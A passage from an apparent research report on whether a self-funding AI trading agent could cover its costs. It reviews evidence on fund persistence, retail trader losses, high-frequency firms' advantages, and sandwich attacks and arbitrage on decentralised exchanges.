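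Performance persisted more over shorter periods. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 29 percent of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023 stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 6.25 percent expected by chance. The previous year's report found that none had. A likely reason for the jump is that large companies beat smaller ones in each of the three years to 2025, so a fund that favoured the largest could do well in all three years with the same bet. This would be another case of Carhart's explanation, in which a fund's repeated success comes from the shares it happens to hold.

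Longer records outside the United States show no sign of lasting skill. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard*, 408 global share funds were in the top half over the five years to 2020. Only 16 percent of them were in the top half again over the next five years, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The same company's *Canada Persistence Scorecard* found more three-year repeat winners than expected by chance in five of seven categories, but fewer five-year repeat winners in all seven.

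### Skill measured in dollars

All of these comparisons use percentages. Berk and van Binsbergen (2013), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argue that this is the wrong unit. A manager who earns an alpha of 5 percent on $10 million takes $500,000 a year out of the market. One who earns 1 percent on $10 billion takes $100 million, and is surely the more valuable employee. Their measure of skill is therefore

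value extracted = alpha before fees × money under management

When a fund does well, investors put more money into it. The manager then has to make larger trades, which move prices, or buy less promising shares, and the percentage return falls. In a model that Jonathan Berk and Richard Green published in 2004, money flows in until the return after fees is no better than an index fund's. Investors should therefore expect an alpha of zero after fees even from a skilled manager, who earns more in fees because the fund is bigger.

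By this measure, Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund extracted about $2 million a year (the version published in 2015 gave $3.2 million). Differences between funds lasted up to ten years, and managers with higher current pay went on to perform better. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain fund rankings.

Fama and French had already rejected the 2004 model's predictions. The model implies that the typical alpha after fees is zero, but Fama and French measured −0.8 to −1 percent a year. In the model, investors as a group also beat the market before costs, which Sharpe's arithmetic rules out. Fama and French did find that the best results were weaker among larger funds, as the model predicts. But the worst results were no milder among those funds, although the model implies they should be, because investors leave unskilled managers before their funds grow large.

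The choice of measure hardly matters for a self-funding agent. It trades a small, fixed sum of its own money, so the dollars it extracts are its alpha times that sum. The average fund in Fama and French's sample held $648 million. For a fund of that size, extracting $2 million to $3.2 million a year is a return of very roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent, or $30 to $50 on $10,000. Good managers make a living because they apply a small edge to other people's savings. An agent could look for outside investors too, but it would then need customers.

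Berk and van Binsbergen's argument is also encouraging for small traders. If returns fall as a fund grows, the first few thousand dollars in a strategy should earn much more per dollar than a fund's last million, because a $10,000 account rarely moves a price. Large funds' returns don't show how much the best small opportunities earn, because those opportunities are too small for a large fund to rely on.

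### The Medallion exception

A trader with such opportunities would do well to refuse new money. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has done this with its Medallion fund, which trades almost entirely for the firm's staff and pays out profits to stay at around $10 billion. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts Medallion's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66 percent a year before fees and 39 percent after them. An agent earning 66 percent a year would need about $18,000 in capital to pay a $12,000 bill from one year's profit.

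Outsiders cannot fully check these percentages, because Medallion is private and publishes no audited returns. There is better evidence for the scale of the profits. In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee reported that an options arrangement between Renaissance and two banks had produced about $34 billion in trading profits between 1999 and 2013. In 2021 Renaissance insiders agreed to pay up to $7 billion to settle a tax dispute over the arrangement, which suggests the gains were real. But neither sum is enough to confirm the yearly percentages, which also depend on how much capital and borrowed money the trades used.

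The Medallion fund's record is strong evidence that it is possible to beat the market, but it is a much weaker guide to a newcomer's chances, because the fund is famous for having done better than thousands of others.

### People trading their own accounts

Individual traders resemble a small AI agent more closely than professionals do, both in how much capital they have and in the prices they get. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996 in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000). The average household earned 16.4 percent a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9 percent. The fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4 percent, and the fifth that traded least earned 18.5 percent.

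Before costs, the frequent traders did about as well as the other groups, but a typical purchase and sale cost them about 3 percent in commissions and 1 percent in spread. Many brokers have since abolished commissions on shares, so trading as often would cost less today. Barber and Odean did not count how many households lost money or lived off their gains. In a rising market, most would have made money, but less than they would have with an index fund.

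Day traders, who open and close positions within the same day, have a poorer record. *Do Individual Day Traders Make Money?* (2004), by Barber and Odean with Yi-Tsung Lee and Yu-Jane Liu, uses complete trading records from Taiwan for 1995 to 1999. It finds that more than eight in ten day traders lost money in a typical six-month period. Heavy day traders made profits before trading costs, but not enough to cover those costs.

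*The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), by the same four economists, ranked day traders by one year's results and followed them into the next, using data for 1992 to 2006. The top 500 earned 0.379 percent a day after fees in the following year. That return can't be an accident of the ranking, because it comes from a different year. An agent that matched it on $10,000 every trading day would make about $9,500 a year. This is the best evidence that a small account can produce an income, but fewer than 1 percent of day traders could reliably earn more than their costs.

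*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009) examines who gained from individual investors' trading losses in Taiwan. From 1995 to 1999, trading reduced individuals' combined returns by 3.8 percentage points a year and raised institutions' by 1.5 points, with each figure measured against that group's own portfolio. Virtually all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, the kind takers place.

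In *Day Trading for a Living?*, Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti (2020) followed everyone who began to day trade Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of 19,646 beginners, 1,551 kept going for more than 300 trading days, and 97 percent of those lost money. Seventeen of the 1,551, or 1.1 percent, earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage of $16 a day. Eight, or 0.5 percent, earned more than a bank teller's starting salary of $54 a day. Over 250 trading days, that salary comes to $13,500, a little more than the $12,000 bill used above.

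The most successful of the study's 1,551 traders averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. A trader with no edge and the same standard deviation would have about a 2 percent chance of averaging at least that much over 300 days. Among 1,551 traders, at least one should do so by luck, so even the best result in the study is weak evidence of skill. The study also found no sign that the traders improved with practice.

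The largest sample comes from India, where the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), studies individuals who trade equity derivatives (futures and options on shares and share indices). Its September 2024 study covers more than 10 million people over the three years to March 2024. It found that 93 percent lost money and only 1 percent made more than 100,000 rupees (about $1,200) after costs, a sum far below a living wage over three years. SEBI's July 2025 study found that 91 percent lost money in the year to March 2025, on average about 110,000 rupees each, even though SEBI had tightened its rules during that year.

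Many Europeans trade contracts for difference, in which a broker pays or charges the customer for the change in an asset's price, usually with leverage. The European Securities and Markets Authority reported in 2018 that 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts typically lost money on them. Since August of that year, brokers have had to display the percentage of their own retail accounts that lost money over the past 12 months. The same rules capped retail customers' leverage on cryptocurrencies at 2 times, compared with the 20 times that Claude chose in Alpha Arena.

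| Study | Traders and period | Share losing money | Share earning a living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber and Odean | 66,465 US households, 1991–96 | Not given | Not given |
| Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean | Taiwanese day traders, 1992–2006 | Over 80% per half-year (1995–99) | Not given; under 1% reliably profitable |
| Chague and colleagues | 1,551 persistent Brazilian day traders, starting 2013–15 | 97% | 0.5% above a bank teller's pay |
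| SEBI | Indian derivatives traders, year to March 2025 | 91% | Not given |
| European regulator | Retail accounts in contracts for difference, reported 2018 | 74–89% | Not given |

The loss shares are not directly comparable. A longer period gives costs more time to turn a small early profit into a loss. The European figures count accounts, and one person may have several. The Brazilian figure leaves out more than 18,000 people who stopped earlier, but including them might not have lowered it, since losing money is a common reason to stop.

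### Whether an AI agent would do better

An agent might avoid some of the habits that cost people money, such as trading out of boredom or keeping a losing share out of pride. It can also watch a market all night and read a company's accounts in seconds.

Barber and Odean's most active households earned about seven percentage points a year less than the least active ones, a gap that discipline would have closed. But the least active households earned close to the market return, which an agent can get from an index fund. Language models also aren't inherently disciplined, as their overtrading in Nof1's trial runs showed.

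Trading for longer hours helps only a trader who has an edge. More than 300 days of practice did not help the Brazilian traders, and each additional hour adds to the cost of an agent's model calls.

Mutual funds have long paid teams of analysts to read everything a company publishes, and few of those funds cover their costs. An AI agent can do the same reading faster and for far less money, but so can its competitors. Reading speed would help most where few others look, for instance among companies too small for a large fund to invest in. The fund studies don't show whether an agent could profit this way.

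An agent's low running costs may be a more dependable advantage. A Brazilian trader had to make $54 a day to match a bank teller's wage, but a model that costs $43 a year needs to earn very little to cover its costs. The relevant group is therefore closer to the 3 percent of Brazilian traders who did not lose money than to the 0.5 percent who earned a teller's wage. The odds are still poor, and paying for a server or a data subscription would make them worse.

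Human traders' results are an imperfect guide to how an AI agent would perform. Many day traders are gambling for fun, and a carefully tested program should lose less often than they do. Fund managers are more serious, but they work under restrictions that an agent does not have. They must keep cash ready for customers who want to withdraw, and they often have too much money for the best small trades. A well-built agent might be as diligent as a fund manager and as free of these restrictions as a household investor, but it would also have only a household's capital.

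India's securities regulator, SEBI, found that trading firms using their own money made 330 billion rupees before costs in Indian equity derivatives in the year to March 2024. Foreign investors made 280 billion, while individuals and other traders lost more than 610 billion. Algorithmic trading produced 96 percent of the trading firms' profits and 97 percent of the foreign investors', so individuals were already losing mostly to algorithms. If those individuals had AI agents trade for them, the agents could profit as a group only by taking money from the same firms and foreign investors.

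## What quantitative and high-frequency firms have that a new entrant lacks

Firms that trade by algorithm are earning more than ever. Jane Street is a New York market maker, a firm that posts prices at which others can buy and sell. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* puts its net trading revenue at $39.6 billion for 2025 and more than $40 billion for the first seven months of 2026. In the first quarter of 2026 it made a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026) reports that Hudson River Trading had record trading revenue of $11.4 billion in the second quarter. Citadel Securities had record net trading revenue of $15 billion in nine months, according to Eastmoney's *城堡证券前九个月净交易收入达创纪录的150亿美元*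 (2026).

Some of this money has little to do with trading skill. Jane Street's revenue includes gains on its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. In July 2026 it lost about $15 billion, partly because it had invested in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI shares. A self-funding agent would need only a tiny fraction of such sums, but it would have to earn it in markets where these firms also trade.

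### Speed and the stale quote

An exchange handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so when news reaches everyone at the same moment, only the fastest trader profits. Latency is the delay before a trader's order reaches the exchange, and latency arbitrage means profiting from public news by reacting to it first. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes co-location, in which a firm reduces latency by keeping its computers next to the exchange's. Firms also build microwave links between cities and run their algorithms on specialised chips.

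Suppose an agent offers to sell 100 shares of an index fund at $60.02, a cent above the midpoint. The price of the matching futures contract then jumps in Chicago, and the fund is now worth $60.11 a share. The agent should cancel its stale offer, which is nine cents too low, but a fast firm's order arrives first and buys the 100 shares. The firm makes about $9, and the agent is $9 worse off than if it had cancelled in time. The firm didn't forecast anything, since anyone watching the futures price could see what the fund was worth.

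Until recently nobody knew how much money such races involved, because ordinary market data include the winning order but not the ones that came too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this by using the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 350 large British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These records include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so a race can be identified by a cluster of successful and failed messages aimed at the same quote.

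For each of the 100 largest companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. A language model that takes two seconds to answer is at least 200,000 times too slow. The margins are so small that in about 4 percent of races the exchange's computers happened to process the winner's message first even though it arrived after the loser's.

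Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They also made 87 percent of the losing attempts, so they were mostly racing each other. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in the largest shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate their worth at about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

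That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from nine weeks of trading in London to every stock exchange. But Jane Street alone took in about eight times as much in 2025 across all its markets, so races over share prices can explain only a small part of what the leading firms earn.

Speed races also cost a slower trader little, as long as it stays out of them. Market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose to faster firms, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this costs other traders about half a basis point of the amount traded. The hypothetical agent that traded $400,000 a month would pay about $20 a month. An agent that holds positions for hours or days can afford that. One that tries to profit from sudden price moves, or to earn the spread by posting quotes, has a much bigger problem because it must compete directly with faster firms.

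### Why a slow trader's orders fill at the wrong time

Adverse selection is the tendency for posted orders to be filled by traders with more or earlier information than whoever posted them. In the example above, most buyers at $60.02 have no special information, and each share they buy earns the agent one cent over the midpoint. Suppose 88 out of 100 sales are like this, and the other 12 happen just after the price has jumped by ten cents.

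| Seller | Ordinary sales | Sales at a stale price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow agent | 88 × 1 cent | 12 × −9 cents | −20 cents |
| Fast firm that cancels in time after half the jumps | 88 × 1 cent | 6 × −9 cents | +34 cents |

The slow agent loses money on the same quotes that earn the fast firm a profit. For a slow trader the average result per share is

h − pJ

where h is half the spread, J the size of a jump and p the share of its sales that follow one. With h at one cent and J at ten, it breaks even only if jumps come before fewer than one sale in ten. It could post a higher price, but then ordinary buyers would go to the fast firm.

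In the London data, the top six firms did about 80 percent of the taking in races but posted only 42 percent of the quotes taken. On balance, the races therefore moved money from slower firms to faster ones. The slower firms included professionals with far better equipment than a rented server.

Adverse selection also hurts an agent that only wants to buy cheaply. Suppose its forecasts are right 55 percent of the time, and it posts a limit order to buy just below the market whenever it expects the price to rise. If the price is about to fall, the order always fills. If the price is about to rise, the order fills only 70 percent of the time, because the price often rises before anyone sells to the agent. Out of 100 orders, 38.5 fill before a rise and 45 before a fall. The agent is therefore right on only 46 percent of the trades it gets, and the slightly better price has to make up for that.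 Market orders would let it catch the good trades it misses, but it would pay the spread on every order.

### Fees, order flow and data

Exchanges commonly charge lower fees to customers who trade more. The hypothetical agent with $10,000 paid 4 basis points each way, or $160 a month, and lost $74. A large firm paying 1 basis point on the same trades would pay $40 in fees and gain $46. The agent can't reach the cheaper tier by trading more often, since it would pay the higher fee on the extra trades.

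Some exchanges go further and pay a rebate to whoever posted the quote. A rebate of a fifth of a cent per share would add 20 cents to the slow agent's 100 sales above, just enough for it to break even. Market makers count on this income when they set their prices, which is another reason a trader who doesn't receive it struggles to match those prices.

A few large firms can also choose whom they trade with. In the United States, market makers such as Citadel Securities pay brokers to send them the orders of household investors. These investors seldom know anything the market doesn't, so adverse selection is mild. If only 2 sales in 100 followed a jump, the seller in the table would make 98 − 18 = 80 cents. The market maker can give part of that to the broker and part to the customer, as a slightly better price, and keep the rest. A new agent can't realistically buy such orders. It may benefit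 as a customer, though, because small orders in the shares of large American companies often get a better price than the exchange displays.

Small accounts are also at a disadvantage in buying data, because a dataset costs the same whether its buyer invests $10,000 or $10 billion. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* cites a survey of senior staff at firms that together manage about $2.4 trillion. Of those surveyed, 84 percent said their firms spent between $500,000 and $2.5 million a year on alternative data, such as satellite images and records of card payments. Spending $500,000 would take half a basis point of a $10 billion fund, but it is 50 times the agent's $10,000. The best data is still expensive, even though language models have made messy data much cheaper to process.

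Large firms also do research on execution, the craft of buying or selling without moving the price. This helps them more than it would help a small agent, as a common rule of thumb for price impact shows:

price impact = daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

If a share moves 2 percent and trades $1 billion on a typical day, a $100 million order moves its price by about 0.6 percent, which costs the trader $632,000. A firm that cuts this impact by a tenth saves $63,000 on one order. For an agent placing a $10,000 order, the impact costs about 63 cents, so its small size is an advantage and it would gain almost nothing from reducing the impact.

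### Cheap money and thousands of bets

Many professional trades earn a thin margin on borrowed money. If a position yields 6 percent a year, a firm that borrows at 5 percent earns 1 percent, while an agent that borrows at 8 percent loses 2 percent. The gap is narrower in perpetual futures, where everyone on the same side pays the same funding rate. But a firm can still raise new money when a position goes against it, while the exchange liquidates the position of an agent that can't. Jane Street was preparing to sell $14.6 billion of bonds when its July loss became known, and large investors including Pimco and Fidelity still bought them.

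Large firms can also live off an edge that is almost too small to notice. Aquilina and colleagues mention a remark by Robert Mercer, a former co-head of Renaissance Technologies, that the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time, and a similar statement from the high-frequency firm Virtu that 51 to 52 percent of its trades made money. If each trade wins or loses the same amount, a trader who is right 50.75 percent of the time gains 0.015 of that amount on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Over N independent trades the average gain grows with N but the standard deviation only with √N, so

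expected gain ÷ standard deviation = 0.015 × √N

| Trades in a year | Ratio | Chance of a profitable year |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.23 | 59% |
| 4,444 | 1 | 84% |
| 17,778 | 2 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | practically certain |

The hypothetical agent makes 240 round trips a year. With Mercer's edge and no trading costs, it would lose money in two years out of five. A firm with the same edge that placed a million independent bets a year would essentially never have a losing year. Real bets are never fully independent, which is how Jane Street could lose $15 billion in a month.

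Trading costs put the agent much further behind. If each trade wins or loses 10 basis points, Mercer's edge is worth 0.15 basis points per trade, while the agent's fees, spread and price impact came to 11 basis points. To cover them with Mercer's accuracy, the agent would have to bet on price moves of more than 7 percent. Moves that large take time, so it could make only a few bets. Low costs let a firm use tiny edges, which are plentiful enough for thousands of bets, and that many bets produce profits steady enough for lenders to finance the trading. An agent that copied only one of these advantages would gain little.

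### What the firms do with language models

Established firms use language models too. The British investment firm Man Group built a system called AlphaGPT, which it compares to a research team of three. One agent proposes trading ideas, another writes the code to test them on the firm's own databases, and a third checks the statistics, the risks and whether the idea makes economic sense. Man Group says the system produced dozens of workable ideas in minutes, including some about relationships its researchers had not examined. The hedge fund Balyasny says that about 95 percent of its investment teams use its AI research platform, and that one agent cut the time needed for an economic analysis from two days to about half an hour.

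These are the companies' own claims, and Balyasny's come from an OpenAI customer case study. Republic World, which reports both, rightly treats them as a sign of direction rather than measurements. Neither firm's figures show how much extra money the systems made.

The firms have mostly not let a model trade their money alone. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes "human in the loop" as the rule wherever real money is at stake. At Man Group, an investment committee reviews the reasoning behind each AI-generated signal, and technical staff review the code separately. One fault they look for is drift, in which the model describes one idea but writes code for a slightly different one. Such an error would be hard to notice from the results alone and could cost a large fund millions.

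St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but the caution seems sensible for a firm that already makes money, because it would save little on salaries compared with what it might lose from one unsupervised mistake. A self-funding agent has to accept that risk or pay someone to check its work.

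The same model is also likely to be worth more inside a large firm. Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that agents from the public trading contests should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its research and execution. So better models won't necessarily close the gap between an entrant and the incumbents, because the incumbents can combine each new model with their other resources.

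### Opportunities too small for a large firm

The best argument for the entrant is that large firms don't pursue small profits. If a researcher costs a firm $200,000 a year and can manage ten strategies, each strategy has to earn at least $20,000 a year to cover the salary. An agent that consults qwen3.7-plus every hour for $174 a year could profit from a strategy that earns $1,000. The firms' insistence on human review also helps the agent, because a committee has to spend time on every strategy, however little it cost a model to find.

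Language models are also good at work that people find tedious, such as reading the filings of obscure companies. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested something close to this by having language models score news headlines about companies. The scores significantly predicted the companies' stock returns the next day, and did so better than older methods of analysing text.

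A portfolio built on GPT-4's scores got the market's initial reaction right on about 90 percent of days, but that reaction happened too fast to trade on. Traders could still act on drift, the tendency of a price to keep moving in the same direction afterwards. The scores predicted drift too, most strongly for small companies and after bad news. Larger models generally forecast better, so a more expensive model may be worth paying for in this task, unlike in DXRG's replay.

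Lopez-Lira and Tang explain the drift with a model in which traders can process only so much information and so react too little at first, while costs and risks keep others from correcting the price. This fits their finding that the predictable returns were largest for small companies, which fewer people follow. But those companies' shares are also the hardest to trade. To profit from bad news about a share it doesn't own, an agent has to borrow the share and sell it, and shares in small companies are often expensive to borrow or unavailable.

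The strategy's returns also fell as more people adopted language models. The economics of costly information would predict this decline, but over so short a history it could have other causes. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that language models, unlike earlier advances in machine learning, became available to almost everyone at once, which would give early users little time to profit before competitors caught up.

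### Whether small niches last

The price-impact rule gives a rough estimate of how quickly competitors can use up a small opportunity. In this example, a small company's shares trade $1 million a day and move 3 percent on a typical day. An agent notices something in a filing that will raise the price by 1 percent by the next day. It buys $10,000 of shares, sells them the next day and pays the price impact on both trades. The other rows show what happens if more agents with $10,000 each make the same trade at the same time.

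| Agents making the trade | Price impact, in and out | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60% | $40 |
| 2 | 0.85% | $15 |
| 3 | 1.04% | −$4 |

A single agent that found one such trade a week would make about $2,000 a year, a return of 20 percent, before paying the spread. In a thinly traded share, the spread could take the whole $40 profit. A large firm such as Jane Street would not bother with a trade this small, but competition from two other agents would be enough to ruin it. The crowding in DXRG's contest suggests that agents running on the same few models are likely to find the same filings.

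Niches should last longer when finding them takes something a rival can't rent, such as a dataset the agent collected over several years or access to a market that few programs can connect to. Secrecy would help too. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge, but he also argues that beginners sometimes see what incumbents miss and that a successful beginner would keep quiet about it. The lack of public success stories is therefore only moderate evidence that profitable agents don't exist.

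The outlook is worse for niches that any agent can find with a public model and public text. Many of the competitors there will belong to hobbyists who pay for the computing out of their salaries and keep trading when they lose money. They can push the profit from a niche below the cost of running a model, and an agent that has to pay its own bills would be the first to leave. If all the searchers had to support themselves, an agent with average costs could hope to break even, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, which is all a self-funding agent strictly needs.

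## Competing with bots that reorder blockchain transactions

An agent with a crypto wallet can trade on a decentralised exchange, a blockchain program that swaps tokens without a broker. On a conventional exchange, speed decides who trades first, but a blockchain processes transactions in batches called blocks, and a trader can also pay for an earlier place in the next block.

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied bots that profit from the order of transactions and introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit available to whoever decides that order. Ethereum, the network they studied, replaced its miners in 2022, and the usual term is now maximal extractable value (MEV).

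In one example from Daian and colleagues, someone offered in November 2018 to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token from another trader and sold it to this buyer in a single transaction. The blockchain carries out such a transaction completely or not at all, so the bot did not risk buying tokens it then couldn't sell. Daian and colleagues put the total revenue from trades of this kind at more than $6 million by 2019.

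Several bots often found the same opportunity and bid against each other by raising the transaction fees they offered. In one contest, a second bot joined 1.6 seconds after the first. It raised its own bid by 15 percent after another 0.03 seconds, and the first bot topped that bid within 0.06 seconds.

### How a pool sets its price

Many decentralised exchanges have no posted bids and asks. People deposit two tokens in a pool, and a formula sets the price at which anyone can swap one for the other. The most common formula is the constant-product rule:

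x × y = k

Here x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and a swap must leave their product k unchanged. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EVAGE*, give the amount of the second token that a trader receives for paying in q units of the first as

y(1 − f)q / (x + (1 − f)q)

where f is the pool's fee.

In a pool that holds $1 million and 1 million tokens, a token costs $1. If there is no fee, an agent that pays in $10,000 raises the dollar side to $1,010,000. The token side must then fall to 990,099, so the agent receives 9,901 tokens and loses about 1 percent to price impact, even if no bot interferes. In a pool a hundred times as large, the same order would lose about $1.

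### From wallet to block

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) traces an order through four stages. The user decides on a trade, an application such as a wallet or trading bot writes and signs the transaction, a relay service passes it on, and a block producer puts it in a block.

On Ethereum, the relay traditionally broadcasts the order to the public mempool, a waiting area that anyone can read. Traders called searchers run bots that look for profit opportunities there and in prices elsewhere. They send their own transactions to builders, companies that assemble complete blocks, and offer to pay for a good position. Every 12 seconds, a randomly chosen validator publishes the next block, normally the one from the builder that bids most. Part of a searcher's profit therefore goes to the builder, and from there to the validator.

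Other networks show pending orders to fewer people. Base and Arbitrum are secondary networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum. Each has a single operator, the sequencer, that receives the orders and decides their sequence. Solana sends each order only to the next few validators due to produce a block.

### What a sandwich takes from its victim

In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it. In the pool above, the agent's $10,000 order might meet a bot with $5,000:

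| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Bot buys with $5,000 | 1,005,000 | 995,025 | 4,975 tokens |
| Agent buys with $10,000 | 1,015,000 | 985,222 | 9,803 tokens |
| Bot sells its 4,975 tokens | 1,009,900 | 990,197 | $5,100 |

The bot gains about $100 and the agent ends up with 98 fewer tokens. The hypothetical agent that made 20 round trips a month had $70 left before paying for its model, so one such sandwich would eliminate the month's profit.

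The agent's main defence is a slippage limit, the smallest amount it will accept. If it tolerates 1 percent less than the 9,901 tokens it expected, the order fails unless it yields at least 9,802, so the bot in the table could take little more. With no limit, a bot with $1 million would leave the agent only 2,488 tokens. With a limit of 0.1 percent, the agent could lose at most about $10. But a tight limit makes the order fail when ordinary price movements exceed it, and the agent may still have to pay the network fee.

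Pool fees make small orders unprofitable to attack. The agent's purchase raises the token's price by a fraction of roughly 2q/x, which is the most the bot can earn on each dollar, and the bot pays the fee f twice. The attack is therefore profitable only if q/x is larger than f. With a fee of 0.3 percent, an order would not be worth attacking if it were below about $3,000 in this pool, or about $300,000 in a pool a hundred times as large.

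Real losses can exceed 1 percent. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a trader who swapped 0.83 ether (about $2,000) for a token called RATO on 10 May 2025. The trader received 157.4 million tokens instead of 167.1 million, a loss of 5.8 percent, and the attacker took in about $128 before costs. The 167.1 million figure is based on the average price the attacker paid on an order nearly twice as large, so it probably understates what the victim would have received without the attack.

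### Whether private routes help

An agent can avoid the public mempool by sending its order privately to builders. Many traders do this already. Heimbach and colleagues estimate that the share of Ethereum swaps visible in the public mempool fell from 60 percent in mid-2023 to below 20 percent in mid-2026. They also counted sandwiches by persistent bots over those three years:

| Network and route | Who can see a pending order | Sandwiches | Attackers | Gross profit |
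|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, public | Anyone | 1.79 million | 195 bots | Not given |
| Ethereum, private | Relay, builders and sometimes searchers | 30,607 | 7 bots, one operator | $622,000 |
| Solana | Application, relay and the next few validators | 28.0 million | 8,631 bots | $383.4 million |
| Base | Relay and sequencer | 1,889 | 4 bots | $3,000 |
| Arbitrum | Relay and sequencer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

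Private routes on Ethereum seem to work well but not perfectly. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwich attacks on private orders in November and December 2024, which cost victims $409,237, or about $131 per order. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer, and think gaps in the mempool records had made some public orders look private. On secondary networks, *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwiching.

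Some private routes show orders to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards and return part of their profit to the user. These order-flow auctions forbid sandwich attacks, but about 63 percent of sandwich victims on private Ethereum routes had appeared in at least one auction's records. This doesn't prove that the auctions leaked those orders, but a wallet may send one order through several services, and a searcher who sees a partial description from each can combine them. An agent is probably safer using a single route that doesn't share its orders with searchers.

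Trading on Solana is much more dangerous. The average sandwich attack there earned about $14 before fees, and the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading applications. Users of one, Axiom, made up 41 percent of victims in the second quarter of 2025, at least 13 times Axiom's share of all trades. Nearly all of those victims' orders carried a flag meant to prevent front-running, but the flag covers only one of the paths an order can take to a validator. Axiom's users may also trade more obscure tokens in smaller pools, which would attract attackers even if the application did not leak their orders.

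Trading on a fixed schedule can also make an agent's orders predictable. On Base, three wallets sold similar amounts of ether about every two minutes, more than 230 times, and a bot placed its trades around theirs, apparently without seeing any pending orders. The bot grossed only $206, because the amounts were small and its predictions were often wrong. An agent whose harness trades at regular intervals would be safer if it varied the timing and size of its orders.

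Sandwich attacks should be a minor cost for an agent that trades popular tokens in large pools, uses a private route and sets a sensible slippage limit. An agent that buys newly launched tokens on Solana could lose its whole edge to them.

### Arbitrage and the auction for first place

Searchers also make money from price differences between markets, without attacking anyone's order. Suppose the token in the example rises to $1.02 on Binance, a large centralised exchange, while the pool's price is still $1. A searcher buys from the pool until its price is also $1.02, which costs $9,950.50, and sells the tokens on Binance for $10,049.50. The $99 gain comes from the people who supplied the pool's reserves. Other traders benefit because the pool's price is now up to date.

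Only the first searcher to reach the pool gets the $99. If two searchers can both get a transaction into the next block, each would rather pay the builder $90 than lose the trade, so they outbid each other until the builder collects most of the profit.

Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, examined 7.2 million such trades on Ethereum from August 2023 to March 2025. They could see only the half of each trade that took place on the blockchain, so they estimated the other half from Binance prices.

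| Searcher | Revenue ($ million) | Paid to builders ($ million) | Kept ($ million) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | 71.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 34% |
| SCP | 71.1 | 57.4 | 13.7 | 19% |
| Kayle | 28.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 43% |
| Sixteen others | 63.0 | 23.2 | 39.8 | 63% |
| All 19 | 233.8 | 143.7 | 90.1 | 39% |

The profits are upper estimates because Wu and colleagues left out the price impact of the trades on Binance. However, much of what the two largest searchers paid to builders stayed within the same business, because SCP operates together with the builder beaverbuild, and Wintermute with the builder rsync. Beaverbuild alone made about $67 million in profit over the period.

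The three leading searchers took 73 percent of the revenue over the whole period and about 90 percent in early 2025. By October 2024, only 12 of the 19 searchers were still active. Kayle's rise began around June 2024, when it seems to have made an exclusive deal with another builder, Titan. On days when Kayle had a larger share of the arbitrage volume in Titan's blocks, Titan tended to win more blocks, so the deal would have benefited both.

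There is no reliable figure for total MEV. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an estimate of about $675 million for arbitrage and sandwiches on Ethereum before the network replaced its miners, but stresses that totals depend heavily on the method. An agent could cover its expenses only from realised MEV, which the survey defines as what searchers and block producers took after failures and costs, as opposed to the potential MEV that a perfect trader could have taken.

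### Whether an agent could earn a living as a searcher

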